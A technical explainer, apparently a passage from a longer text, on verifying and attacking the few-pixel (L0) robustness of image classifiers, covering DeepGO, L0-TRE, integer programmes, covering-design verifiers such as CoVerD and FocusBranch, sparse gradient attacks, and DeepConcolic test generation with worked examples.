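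DeepGO needs only a Lipschitz constant and the network's outputs, so it isn't limited to ReLU networks. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska show that sigmoid, tanh and softmax layers have Lipschitz constants too.

A large K makes the search slow, because the teeth are deep. DeepGO can therefore estimate K from the samples, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor η greater than 1. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska argue that this doesn't affect convergence, because the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit. But a search stops after a finite number of samples, when the estimate may still be far too low.

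In the same example, estimating K from samples can give a wrong answer if the tester wants the *highest* lead instead. The two end samples differ by 0.1, so with η = 1.5 the estimate of K is 0.15. This puts the highest lead between 0.4 and 0.425, a range narrower than a tolerance of 0.05, so the search stops. The true maximum is 1, reached whenever x1 is between 0.1 and 0.4. A result is a proof only if K comes from the weights or some other valid bound.

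### Searching over several inputs

DeepGO handles several inputs by nesting one search inside another. For two inputs, the outer search picks a value of the first input, and the inner search finds the lowest lead over all values of the second. That lowest lead serves as one sample for the outer search. Each additional input adds another level of nesting.

The number of network evaluations grows quickly with the number of inputs searched. If every one-dimensional search took nine samples, two inputs would take 81 evaluations and eight would take about 43 million. An adaptive version reduces this number by keeping all unfinished searches open and sampling next in the most promising one.

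The errors also add up, though only linearly. If the inner and outer searches are each accurate to within 0.05, the result is accurate to within 0.1.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska tested DeepGO on seven classifiers, with 5 to 19 layers, for MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They chose four groups of eight pixels by hand and let the pixels in one group at a time take any value. For one image of a zero, the network's confidence in the correct label stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%, so they concluded that no change to those eight pixels could alter the label. With another network and image, the confidence could fall to 1.8%.

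The first conclusion depends on what the tolerance of 0.05 covers. If 0.05 is the total error, the confidence can't fall below about 69%, and the label can't change. If each of the eight nested searches had an error of 0.05, the total could reach 0.4, and the label could change.

DeepGO was also fast on networks with only two inputs, averaging about five seconds across six of them. This was 36 times faster than Sherlock, the tool of Dutta and colleagues that alternates local search with integer programmes. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska took Sherlock's times from its own paper, where it ran on a more powerful computer. Two inputs are the best case for DeepGO, though, because its running time depends mainly on how many inputs can change, while Sherlock's depends more on the number of neurons.

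DeepGO does only the second part of an L0 search. It finds how far changing a given set of pixels can move the output, but it doesn't choose the pixels.

### How L0-TRE chooses the pixels

L0-TRE tries every subset of a given size. It uses a plain grid of values within each subset instead of the sawtooth search, because a graphics processor can evaluate a whole grid at once. Ruan and colleagues describe the following procedure, which starts with t = 1:

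1. List every subset of t inputs.
2. For each subset, run the network on a grid of values for those inputs, with all the others fixed at the seed.
3. In each subset, keep the grid point where the network's confidence in the seed's label is lowest. Rank the subsets by how much confidence they lose.
4. Check the label at the top-ranked subset's grid point. If it has changed, the L0 distance is t and the search is over. If not, record that no change to t or fewer inputs can alter the label. This is the lower bound.
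5. Apply the changes from the top-ranked subset, then add those from the second, the third and so on until the label changes. The number of changed inputs is an upper bound.
6. Undo any changes that the new label doesn't need.
7. Increase t by one and repeat.

For example, in the network with inputs p, q, r and s, step 2 takes 16 evaluations at t = 1 if each input is sampled at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The largest increases in score B are 0.525 for r, 0.4375 for s, and 0.15 each for p and q. No single change brings score B to 1.6, so the L0 distance is at least 2.

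Step 5 applies the changes in order, and score B rises to 0.525, 0.9625, 1.1125 and then 2.8625, when the label changes. This gives an upper bound of 4. In step 6, undoing r lowers the score to 2.3375 and undoing s as well lowers it to 1.9, which is still enough to keep the new label. Undoing p or q would bring the old label back. The upper bound is now 2, the same as the lower bound, so the search finishes without trying any pairs.

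Removing unneeded changes therefore makes up for some of the weakness of ranking inputs one at a time, but not always. If p had no effect on its own, every sampled value of p would look equally good, and step 3 might keep a value too small to help when q also changes.

The user can stop L0-TRE after any round and still have both bounds. This matters because the grids grow so fast. With four samples per pixel, one image needs this many evaluations:

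| Subset size t | 14 × 14 image | 28 × 28 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2 | 305,760 | 4,910,976 |
| 3 | 79,089,920 | 5,120,510,976 |

Ruan and colleagues went up to t = 3 on small images and t = 2 on full-sized ones. For larger distances, L0-TRE depends on steps 5 and 6 to find a good upper bound.

The procedure can also change a neuron's state. Sun and colleagues do this in DeepConcolic by making that state the objective of the search. It is then natural to rank subsets by how far each one moves the neuron's u. The formula that Ruan and colleagues print for switching a neuron on wrongly requires the neuron to be on at the original input and off at the new one, so an implementation needs to swap the two states.

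### Distances and speed

Ruan and colleagues ran L0-TRE on 5,300 test images with a small MNIST classifier for 14 × 14 images, using a grid step of 0.25. In the first round (t = 1), each image took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. The midpoint between the two bounds averaged 1.97 pixels over all the images, which is within 7% of the final estimate of 2.1. The estimate therefore settles quickly, but 2.1 may still be wrong because every round uses the same grid.

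One difficult image shows how much a second round can help. At t = 1, its upper bound was 27 pixels and the gap between the bounds was 26. At t = 2, the gap fell to 1. (Ruan and colleagues call the gap an "uncertainty radius", although they define the radius as half the gap.)

They also compared L0-TRE with other ways of finding adversarial examples, using 1,000 test images. JSMA follows gradients and changes one or two pixels at a time, and C&W is the attack of Carlini and Wagner. DLV, SafeCV and DeepGame search without gradients. On MNIST, the results were:

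| Method | Pixels changed by L0-TRE in comparison | Speed advantage of L0-TRE |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | fewer | 18 times |
| C&W | about the same | 100 times |
| DLV | fewer | 1,050 times |
| SafeCV | fewer | 357 times |
| DeepGame | about the same | not stated |

On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed the fewest pixels, an average of 2.62. It used t = 1 and a grid step of 0.5, so it sampled only two values per dimension. The CIFAR-10 classifier was only 78.3% accurate, and a more accurate one might take more changes to fool.

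The comparison has other limits. Ruan and colleagues allowed C&W 100 iterations, and more might have found smaller changes but taken longer. JSMA needs a target label, and they ran it for every wrong label. An average over all those labels would be higher than the distance to the nearest label change. Much of L0-TRE's speed also comes from parallel hardware, since moving it from a CPU to a GPU made it 38 times faster on MNIST and 93 times faster on CIFAR-10. The results date from 2018, so they don't include comparisons with newer attacks.

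L0-TRE needs only the network's outputs, so it can run on large networks if t is small. Ruan and colleagues applied it with t = 1 to five classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For one image, the bounds for AlexNet met at 2 pixels, while the estimate for VGG-16 was 15 pixels. They also found that the deeper of two similar networks was less robust on this image, but one image is very little evidence for a general claim about depth.

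Another experiment compared seven MNIST classifiers with different architectures. The most accurate, at 99.41%, was less robust than the least accurate, at 97.75%. Accuracy on ordinary images is therefore a poor guide to how many changed pixels a network can tolerate. But Ruan and colleagues trained only one copy of each architecture, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### What a coarse grid can miss

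As with the exact verifiers, L0-TRE's lower bounds are harder to check than its upper bounds. Ruan and colleagues state that a lower bound from L0-TRE means the network is "guaranteed to be safe" for changes to that many pixels, but a grid can't support this claim without a further condition.

The example network shows why. With x2 fixed at 0.2 and a step of 0.25, the samples of x1 give these leads:

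| x1 | Score B | Lead of label A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
| 0.875 | 0.575 | 0.425 |

Changing x1 alone can change the label. At x1 = 0, score B is 7·0.2 = 1.4 and the lead is −0.4. The label changes for every x1 below about 0.057, but all four samples miss this interval, and the lowest lead among them is 0.425. Sampling at evenly spaced midpoints would need at least nine points to find the interval.

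L0-TRE would still get the right distance for this seed. With x1 fixed at 0.6, the sample x2 = 0.875 gives score B a value of 2.9, so the grid includes a point where changing only one input changes the label. But if the tester weren't allowed to change x2, L0-TRE would return a false lower bound.

These four samples are at the midpoints of equal intervals. Ruan and colleagues don't state the positions, but their theorem about the grid assumes that every value is within half a step of a sample. With a step of 0.25, only midpoints satisfy this. A grid that included 0 and 1 would have revealed the label change at x1 = 0 but left wider gaps in the middle of the range, where a deeper network may have its lowest lead.

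The theorem is sound, and it guarantees that the true minimum is at most K times half a step below the lowest sample. In the example, K is 7 for x1, so the lead could be as low as 0.425 − 7·0.125 = −0.45, which allows for the true value of −0.4. The algorithm then mistakenly treats the lowest sample as the true minimum.

To get a valid lower bound, the tester should accept a subset as safe only if its lowest sampled lead is greater than K times half a step. For subsets of several inputs, K must bound the effect of changing all of them at once. A large K requires a fine grid, and at t = 2 halving the step quadruples the number of evaluations. The sawtooth search can need fewer evaluations because it samples more densely only where the lead might be low.

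### Why the largest loss of confidence isn't enough

Step 4 can also miss a label change, even with an infinitely fine grid, because it checks the label only where the seed's label loses the most confidence. With three or more labels, the label can change at a point where the loss is smaller even if it doesn't change where the loss is largest.

Suppose the network is 80% confident in label A at the seed, and changing either of two pixels gives these confidences:

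| Changed pixel | A | B | C | Loss for A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.35 | B |

L0-TRE ranks the first pixel higher. Changing that pixel leaves the label at A, so L0-TRE wrongly rules out any single change, even though changing the second pixel would alter the label. The same error can occur within one subset, because step 3 keeps only the grid point with the lowest confidence in A.

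The proof in the appendix makes this error explicitly. It assumes that if one subset changes the label, any subset with a larger loss of confidence must change it too. This is true with two labels, because the label changes once confidence falls below 50%. With ten labels, the label has stayed the same if confidence is above 50% and has changed if confidence is below 10%, but between those values it may or may not have changed.

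The repair needs no extra runs of the network, because L0-TRE has already computed the confidence in every label at every grid point. It can check all the labels directly, or rank by the margin between the original label's confidence and the highest confidence in any other label, instead of by the loss of confidence.

The proof that upper bounds never get worse as t grows relies on a similar assumption, that a larger loss of confidence means fewer changed pixels. An implementer can avoid this assumption by keeping the best input found in any earlier round.

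### The claim of NP-hardness

Ruan and colleagues also say they prove that computing the exact L0 distance is NP-hard. Their proof counts the steps of a grid search over every subset of every size. With m samples per input and n inputs, the total is

(1 + m)ⁿ

For a 28 × 28 image and four samples per pixel, the grid search takes about 10⁵⁴⁸ steps. This doesn't show that the problem itself is hard. The same search would take just as many steps to find the fewest changes that switch a first-layer neuron, a problem that can be solved with a single sort.

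To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one has to translate a known NP-hard problem into it, as Barceló and colleagues do with vertex cover. The conclusion is therefore correct for ReLU networks, but the count doesn't prove it.

### The 2019 version

These objections come from working through the algorithm by hand, not from published criticism. Ruan and colleagues published a conference version in 2019, with the tool renamed DeepTRE. They kept the lower-bound check and the reversed formula for switching on a neuron, and still cited the 2018 appendix for the proof of NP-hardness.

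The 2019 version corrects the definition of the *maximum safe radius*, which should be the largest number of pixels that can change without any risk to the label. This is one less than the L0 distance to the nearest label change. The 2018 definition counted only inputs at a distance strictly below the radius, which made the radius one too high and contradicted the algorithm. The 2019 definition also includes inputs at exactly that distance. Both versions still define robustness as the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so a comparison between the average of 2.1 pixels and another tool's result could be off by up to one pixel.

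## Other solvers for few-value changes

L0-TRE tests values on a grid, so it can miss a label change that lies between two samples. A mixed-integer programme avoids this because its search covers every legal value. It can also determine which inputs to change.

### An exact integer programme

Each input gets a variable b_i, which is 1 if the solver may change that input and 0 if it must leave it at the seed value s_i. Two constraints enforce this:

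x_i − s_i ≤ (1 − s_i)·b_i

s_i − x_i ≤ s_i·b_i

If b_i = 0, both right-hand sides are zero, so x_i must equal s_i. If b_i = 1, x_i can take any value from 0 to 1. The solver minimises the sum of the b_i, which is the L0 distance. Each ReLU keeps its own 0/1 variable, as in the L-infinity programme. To count changed pixels in a colour image, the tester uses one b for all three channels of each pixel.

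For the example network, the objective is to minimise b1 + b2, and the new constraints are:

x1 − 0.6 ≤ 0.4·b1 and 0.6 − x1 ≤ 0.6·b1

x2 − 0.2 ≤ 0.8·b2 and 0.2 − x2 ≤ 0.2·b2

The minimum count is 1. The solver can raise x2 to anything from 0.6375 to 1, or lower x1 to about 0.057 or less. Each of these changes only one value, so the solver may well return x2 = 1, a much larger change than necessary. A second programme can fix the count at 1 and minimise the largest change, which gives (0.6, 0.6375).

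An MNIST image adds 784 of these variables, but the ReLUs are probably the bigger problem. An L0 search lets a pixel go from black to white, so the L-infinity limit is effectively 1. Bounds that ignore how many pixels may change have to allow this for every pixel at once, so very few neurons are stable. Tjeng and colleagues found that, in networks trained to resist changes of 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the L-infinity limit passed 0.102.

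Limiting the number of changed pixels makes the bounds much tighter. Suppose a first-layer neuron has u = −1 on an all-black image, and half of its 784 weights are 0.05 and half are −0.05. If every pixel can change, u can rise by 392 × 0.05 = 19.6, so the neuron might switch on. If only three can change, u rises by at most 0.15 and the neuron stays off. Finding an adversarial example first therefore helps, because its count can serve as the limit. The count is also a whole number, so a solver that already has a solution with three changes can discard any branch whose lower bound is above 2.

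*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) tested an integer programme that checks whether changing at most 3, 4, 5 or 6 pixels can alter the label. On six fully connected MNIST classifiers with 384 to 1,536 neurons, it proved that no such change could alter the label in 1,245 of 1,817 queries, in an average of 58.7 seconds. It proved nothing on convolutional networks. Minimising the number of changed pixels is at least as hard as these queries, since proving that the minimum is 4 requires ruling out every change to 3 or fewer pixels.

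### L1 distance as a linear substitute

Within one linear region, a linear programme can minimise the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, without a 0/1 variable for each input. The solution often changes only a few values.

In the example's region with both neurons on, the label changes when −6·x1 + 8·x2 reaches 1.5. At the seed this expression is −2, so the gap is 3.5. Raising x2 reduces the gap by 8 per unit, and lowering x1 reduces it by 6. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, so the solver changes only x2, by 3.5 / 8 = 0.4375. L-infinity measures only the largest change, so changing x1 by the same amount as x2 doesn't increase the distance, and the solver changes both by 3.5 / 14 = 0.25. The L1 distance of this second solution is 0.5. No other region has a label change at an L1 distance below 0.4375, so in this example minimising L1 also minimises the number of changed values.

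With more inputs, an L1 solver likewise changes the input with the steepest slope until it reaches its limit, then the next steepest, and stops when the label changes. Only the last input changed ends up short of its limit, although each sign constraint that restricts the solution can add one more partial change. An L-infinity solver changes every input that has any effect.

Minimising L1 across all regions still requires 0/1 variables for the ReLUs. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) solved this problem exactly for MNIST, but only the smaller networks were manageable. Its example images show sparse changes under L1 but not under L-infinity. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for faster formulations of problems including this one.

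### When L1 misses the smallest count

L1 can favour several small changes over one larger one. Suppose a score has to rise by 1, and three inputs can raise it:

| Input | Rise per unit of change | Largest possible change | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| q | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| r | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The L1 solution changes p by 0.2 and q by 0.133, for a total of 0.333. Changing r alone by 0.5 would also be enough, so the L0 distance is 1.

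Dividing each change by the largest change possible in that direction corrects this. Changing r gives a scaled total of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, while changing p and q gives 1 + 0.667 = 1.667, so the solver picks r.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives this scaling a theoretical basis. It considers all the inputs that differ from the seed in at most t values, and proves that the smallest convex set containing them consists of the legal inputs whose scaled changes add up to at most t. The integer programme minimises the same scaled sum if each b_i can be a fraction.

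Each changed value adds at most 1 to the scaled sum, so the sum never exceeds the number of changed values. The sum's true minimum, rounded up, is therefore a lower bound on the L0 distance. For the example network, the minimum is 0.4375 / 0.8 = 0.547, which rounds up to 1.

Even the scaled version can return too many changes if the effect of an input levels off. Suppose p, q and r are all zero at the seed, score A is 1, and

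score B = p + 1.25·min(q, 0.4) + 1.25·min(r, 0.4)

A ReLU network can compute min(q, 0.4) as q − max(0, q − 0.4). Raising q and r to 0.4 changes the label with an L1 distance of 0.8. Raising p to 1 also changes the label, but with an L1 distance of 1. Both versions of L1 therefore change two values when changing one would be enough.

The choice of algorithm also affects how many values change. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a gradient attack for L1 with a different algorithm for the nearby norm p = 1.01. The L1 attack changed more values than the p = 1.01 attack on most models. An approximate L1 search may not be as sparse as an exact solution.

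### Covering many small sets with fewer large ones

To prove that no change to t pixels can alter a label, a verifier could check every set of t pixels separately, letting those pixels take any value and fixing the rest at their seed values. Ordinary L-infinity verifiers can do this, since each pixel has its own range. But a 28 × 28 image has about 16 billion sets of four pixels, 2.4 trillion sets of five and 320 trillion sets of six.

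Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, checks larger sets of pixels instead. If no change to a set of 30 pixels can alter the label, no change to any four of those 30 can either. Calzone therefore needs a *covering design*, a collection of larger sets, called blocks, in which every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block.

For example, seven pixels have 21 pairs, but these seven blocks of three contain them all:

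{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

Seven proofs can therefore replace 21. If the verifier can't prove that a block is safe, Calzone splits it into smaller blocks that still cover every set of t pixels inside it. If a block has only t pixels, Calzone solves an integer programme that either proves the block safe or finds an adversarial example.

Larger blocks mean fewer checks, but the verifier is less likely to prove each one safe. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, show this trade-off in a run of their tool CoVerD, on one MNIST image with t = 4:

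| Average pixels per block | Blocks | Share proved safe at that size | Predicted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 292,561 | 94% | 21.2 |
| 41 | 137,561 | 66% | 27.9 |

CoVerD estimated these figures from samples and chose the smaller blocks. The run took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and made 659,326 checks, including those on split blocks. Checking every set of four pixels would have taken about 24,000 times as many. No block had to be split down to four pixels, so CoVerD never called the integer programme.

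CoVerD is faster than Calzone mainly because it starts with a better covering. Some very efficient coverings come from geometry, but they exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them, so Calzone uses general-purpose coverings. For t = 5, these have on average 8.4 times as many blocks as the best known lower bound for blocks of equal size. CoVerD takes a geometric covering of a larger set of points, picks 784 of the points at random to stand for the pixels, and deletes the others from every block. In the example with seven pixels, keeping only pixels 1 to 4 leaves {1,2,4}, {1,3}, {2,3} and {3,4}, plus three single points that the verifier can ignore. These four blocks still cover all six pairs of the remaining pixels.

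Because the blocks now differ in size, the lower bound for equal blocks no longer applies. CoVerD's coverings for t = 5 average 15% below that bound. On images where the label was safe, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. In harder tests with five and six pixels, it finished 73% of the queries within five hours each and proved some six-pixel cases within 42 minutes.

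### Bounds that use the count

CoVerD proves more than necessary within a block of 34 pixels, because it allows all 34 to change when only four may. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's tighter bound uses the limit on how many pixels can change. Verifiers of this kind bound each neuron by a linear function of the inputs. If at most t inputs can change, the lowest value of that function is its value at the seed plus the t most negative contributions from changing an input. Ranking the inputs by these contributions also gives the L0 distance for a single neuron.

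In their illustration, a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 7c, the inputs range from −1 to 1, and at most two can change. The seed is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where the neuron's value is 3.95. The inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. These are the lower bounds that three methods give:

| Inputs considered | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Any two may change | 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6 |
| All three may change | −12 |
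| Scaled changes add up to at most 2, with no range limits | 3.95 − 2·11.55 = −19.15 |

The last bound is low because, without range limits, c can use the whole allowance and go far below −1. The scaled L1 distance is therefore a poor basis for proofs unless the verifier also enforces the legal range. In the full illustration, the network's output must stay at or above zero. The first method proves that it is at least 0.05, while the second proves only that it is at least −1.

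Without splitting, the tighter bound could not prove any image safe against even a one-pixel change on four of the eight networks that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tried. But CoVerD ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on the hardest benchmarks when it used the bound.

### Fixing one pixel at a time

FocusBranch adds another way to divide the search. When up to five pixels may change, it can assume that a particular pixel is among the five and bound the network's output over every choice of the other four. If these bounds show that the label cannot change, it can discard all 15.5 billion sets of five that include that pixel. Otherwise it adds a second pixel to the assumption, then a third, and so on. It also uses coverings, and estimates from samples which approach will be faster.

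Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks, mostly for MNIST, with a limit of 30 minutes per query (an hour for the largest network). They excluded images whose label was already known to change within the limit on the number of changed values.

| Pixels that may change | Queries | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% |

At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 queries, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the tighter bounds and 100 for the original CoVerD. Some of this lead comes from processing many cases at once on each graphics processor. Deng and colleagues also ran both tools without any parallel processing, mostly on queries with five and six pixels. FocusBranch then proved 432 queries and CoVerD with the tighter bounds 352. On convolutional networks, CoVerD was slightly ahead, 155 to 140, so fixing pixels one at a time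 seems to help mainly with fully connected networks.

Five of the 13 networks were also trained against few-pixel changes, which generally makes proofs easier. On the one CIFAR-10 network, FocusBranch proved four of five queries at three pixels. Three colour pixels contain nine input values, so the bounds are looser.

Deng and colleagues also found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for computing bounds, reported some images as safe when they had known adversarial examples. The method itself is sound, but the library's L0 code assumes that inputs range from 0 to 1, and some networks take inputs rescaled to a different range. Before relying on a lower bound, a tester should check that the tool uses the network's input range.

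### Searching with gradients

A tester who only needs a failing input can use a much faster search. Of the early methods, JSMA used gradients to rank pixels by their effect on the label. Carlini and Wagner's L0 method found a small L2 change, restored the pixel that mattered least, and repeated this until it could no longer change the label. The one-pixel attack used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates. According to *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), SparseFool approximates the label boundary by a linear one and uses L1 to keep the changes sparse.

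Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function that a gradient search can follow. If c is the change to one value, its contribution to the count becomes

c² / (c² + σ)

With their setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. For the example network, changing both inputs by 0.25 counts as 1.97, and changing only x2 by 0.4375 counts as 0.99. The function is steep for small changes and almost flat for large ones, so minimising it pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones, whereas minimising L1 pushes equally on both.

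The full objective is this smooth count divided by the number of inputs, plus a loss. While the seed's label still has the highest score, the loss is that label's lead plus 1. Once the label changes, the loss is zero and only the count matters. The divided count is always below 1, so any input that changes the label has a lower objective than any input that doesn't.

Each step follows the gradient, moves any value outside the legal range to the nearest limit, and resets any change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises slightly if the label has changed, to remove more changes, and falls otherwise. After up to 1,000 steps, the search returns the adversarial example with the fewest changes.

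Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks on 18 classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that it succeeded more often, changed fewer values and ran faster. σ-zero gives only an upper bound on the smallest number of values that must change, because failing to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. It also counts the three colour channels separately, so one changed pixel can count as three changes, which is why Deng and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-10 tests.

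They did use σ-zero on MNIST, to look for pixel changes that altered the label before trying to prove that none existed. One fully connected classifier with 1,000 neurons labelled 99 of 100 images correctly. For 40 of these, σ-zero and the verifiers together found a change to at most six pixels that altered the label. FocusBranch proved that no such change existed for another 13, and the other 46 remained undecided.

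Gradients can mislead when a pixel changes by its full range. In the earlier example with

score B = 2·max(0, p + q − 0.8) + 0.6·r + 0.5·s

and all inputs at zero, the gradient is zero for both p and q. A gradient search raises r and s to their limits, where score B is 1.1, and then stops short of the 1.6 it needs. Changing p and q would have been enough.

Two newer attacks, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS, look for a label change within a fixed number of pixels. *SegPAR* (2026) describes how Sparse-PGD separates the size of each change from a mask that selects which pixels to change, and updates both using gradients. Sparse-RS needs only the network's output scores. It tries random values at random pixels and keeps a change only if it helps.

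*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calls Sparse-PGD the strongest gradient attack for a fixed number of pixels, but notes that it accepts every step, even when the gradient is wrong. On two networks trained to resist Sparse-PGD, it missed far more label changes than Sparse-RS. But on ImageNet with 50 pixels, Sparse-RS did worse than a version of Sparse-PGD on three of five models, by 9.8 percentage points on one. The paper proposes using the gradient to choose a change and accepting it only if the loss improves.

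### Choosing a method

If changing up to t pixels provably can't change the label, the L0 distance is at least t + 1. An adversarial example with k changed pixels gives an upper bound of k. A tester can find an upper bound with a gradient search, then use a verifier to rule out smaller counts, starting from one pixel. If the upper and lower bounds are equal, they give the exact distance.

| Method | What it returns | Access needed | Size handled in tests |
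|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programme for the count | Exact L0 distance, or both bounds if stopped early | Weights | 3 to 6 pixels on fully connected MNIST networks with 384 to 1,536 neurons |
| L1 with a fixed activation pattern | Upper bound | Weights | As for other fixed-pattern linear programmes |
| L1 across all patterns | Upper bound, and a lower bound if scaled | Weights | Small MNIST networks |
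| CoVerD | Proof or adversarial example for a chosen count | Weights | Up to 6 pixels on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10 |
| FocusBranch | Proof or adversarial example for a chosen count | Weights | Up to 6 pixels with 4,504 neurons, and 3 pixels with 34,688 |
| σ-zero | Upper bound | Gradients | ImageNet classifiers |
| Sparse-PGD | Upper bound, if it succeeds within a chosen count | Gradients | 50 pixels on ImageNet |
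| Sparse-RS | Upper bound, if it succeeds within a chosen count | Output scores | 50 pixels on ImageNet |

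## Building a test suite with both solvers

A solver returns one new input for one target. To build a test suite, the tester also has to decide which target to try next and which existing input to start from, because a neuron that the solver cannot switch from one input may be easy to switch from another. DeepConcolic, which Sun and colleagues presented in September 2018 at a software engineering conference in Montpellier, automates both decisions.

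DeepConcolic adapts *concolic testing*, a technique for ordinary programs that alternates concrete runs with symbolic solving. The tester runs a program on a concrete input and records its path through the code. A heuristic picks a different path, a solver looks for an input that follows it, and the tester repeats the process with that input. In a ReLU network, the activation pattern corresponds to the path. A network has far too many patterns to solve for each one, so DeepConcolic uses concrete runs to choose which to try.

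### The loop

DeepConcolic starts with a network, one seed and a list of requirements. For neuron coverage, the list has one requirement per hidden neuron. The loop then works as follows:

1. Run the network on every input in the suite and cross off the requirements they meet.
2. From the remaining requirements, pick the input and neuron that look closest to a switch.
3. Call the linear programme for L-infinity, or the global optimiser for L0.
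4. Check that the new input lies within a distance b of some correctly labelled input.
5. If it does, add it to the suite. If not, try again until the cost reaches a set limit, then record the requirement as failed.
6. Repeat until the suite has met every requirement that hasn't failed.

DeepConcolic compares each test's label with that of the nearest correctly labelled input only after the loop has finished, and does not use labels in the search itself. In contrast, DeepXplore's search objective includes disagreement between several networks.

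Sun and colleagues write each requirement as a logical formula over the neurons' values, so the same loop also handles sign-sign coverage and boundary coverage. Checking whether a given suite meets a requirement takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any suite could meet it is NP-complete.

### Picking the input and the neuron

For neuron coverage, DeepConcolic uses the value of u for each uncovered neuron on each input in the suite. These values are all negative. DeepConcolic multiplies each one by a factor for the neuron's layer and picks the neuron-input pair with the highest result.

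The factor is necessary because values in different layers can differ greatly in size. Suppose the lowest u is about −10 in one layer and −100 in the next. Without the factors, a neuron at −1 in the first layer ranks as closer to switching than one at −2 in the second. With factors of 1/10 and 1/100, the values become −0.1 and −0.02, and the second neuron ranks higher. Sun and colleagues estimate the factors by running the network on a large sample of inputs.

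For boundary coverage, the tool ranks neurons by how close u is to the upper or lower bound. For sign-sign coverage, it takes a neuron j and picks the neuron i in the previous layer whose u is closest to zero. This choice does not depend on how far j is from switching sign.

Even with the layer factors, u is only a rough guide to distance, which also depends on the weights. A first-layer neuron with u = −0.1 and absolute weights that sum to 0.2 is 0.5 away under L-infinity, while neuron 2 of the example network, with u = −0.4 and a sum of 2, is only 0.2 away. The ranking would put the farther neuron first. Dividing u by the sum of the absolute weights would correct the order with almost no extra computation, but only in the first layer.

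### The loop on the example network

The example's suite starts with the seed (0.6, 0.2), where neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Only one requirement remains, so the tool pairs the seed with neuron 2. The two solvers return different tests for this pair.

With a margin of 0.01, the linear programme returns (0.395, 0.405) as before, which is 0.205 from the seed. If b is 0.3, the input is valid and the tool adds it to the test suite. Neuron coverage is now 100%, and the label is still A.

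The global optimiser changes one input value at a time. On the grid 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, setting x2 to 0.875 increases u2 the most, to 0.275. The new test is (0.6, 0.875), at an L0 distance of 1. Neuron coverage is again 100%, but score B is 2.9 and the label is B, so this test counts as an adversarial example. The linear programming solver met the same requirement from the same seed without producing one.

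A deeper neuron shows why the order of the targets matters. Suppose the network also has neuron 3 from the earlier example (u3 = v2 − 0.1), and that it has no effect on the scores. If both layer factors are 1, the linear programming version goes through these rounds:

| Round | Starting input | Target | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | neuron 3, u = −0.1 | infeasible | none |
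| 2 | (0.6, 0.2) | neuron 2, u = −0.4 | (0.395, 0.405) | A |
| 3 | (0.395, 0.405) | neuron 3, u = −0.09 | (0.345, 0.455) | B |

Neuron 3 has the highest u, so the tool tries it first, but the programme must keep neuron 2 off and has no solution. Once the tool has a test for neuron 2, it can start from that input and activate neuron 3 with a change of only 0.05. This third test also changes the label, and its distance from the original seed is 0.255, which is still within b. The validity check has to measure distance from the seed because a chain of short steps can end up far from any input with a known label.

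The published pseudocode needs a change to produce these rounds. It ranks failed requirements along with the others, so after round 1 it would pick neuron 3 again and never reach neuron 2. An implementer should make it skip failed requirements until the suite gains a new input, then retry them, because round 3 would never happen without the retry.

The global optimiser needs only one round here. It doesn't have to keep neuron 2 off, so when it targets neuron 3 it finds (0.6, 0.875), which switches on both neurons.

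### Coverage in the 2018 experiments

Sun and colleagues compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore on one MNIST classifier and one CIFAR-10 classifier. Each run started from a single random image and could last up to 12 hours on a 24-core machine. DeepXplore has three modes, which change the lighting, cover part of the image with a rectangle, or black out small patches. These are the average neuron coverage figures:

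| Tool and setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, L-infinity | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, L0 | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, rectangle | 82.68% | 81.48% |
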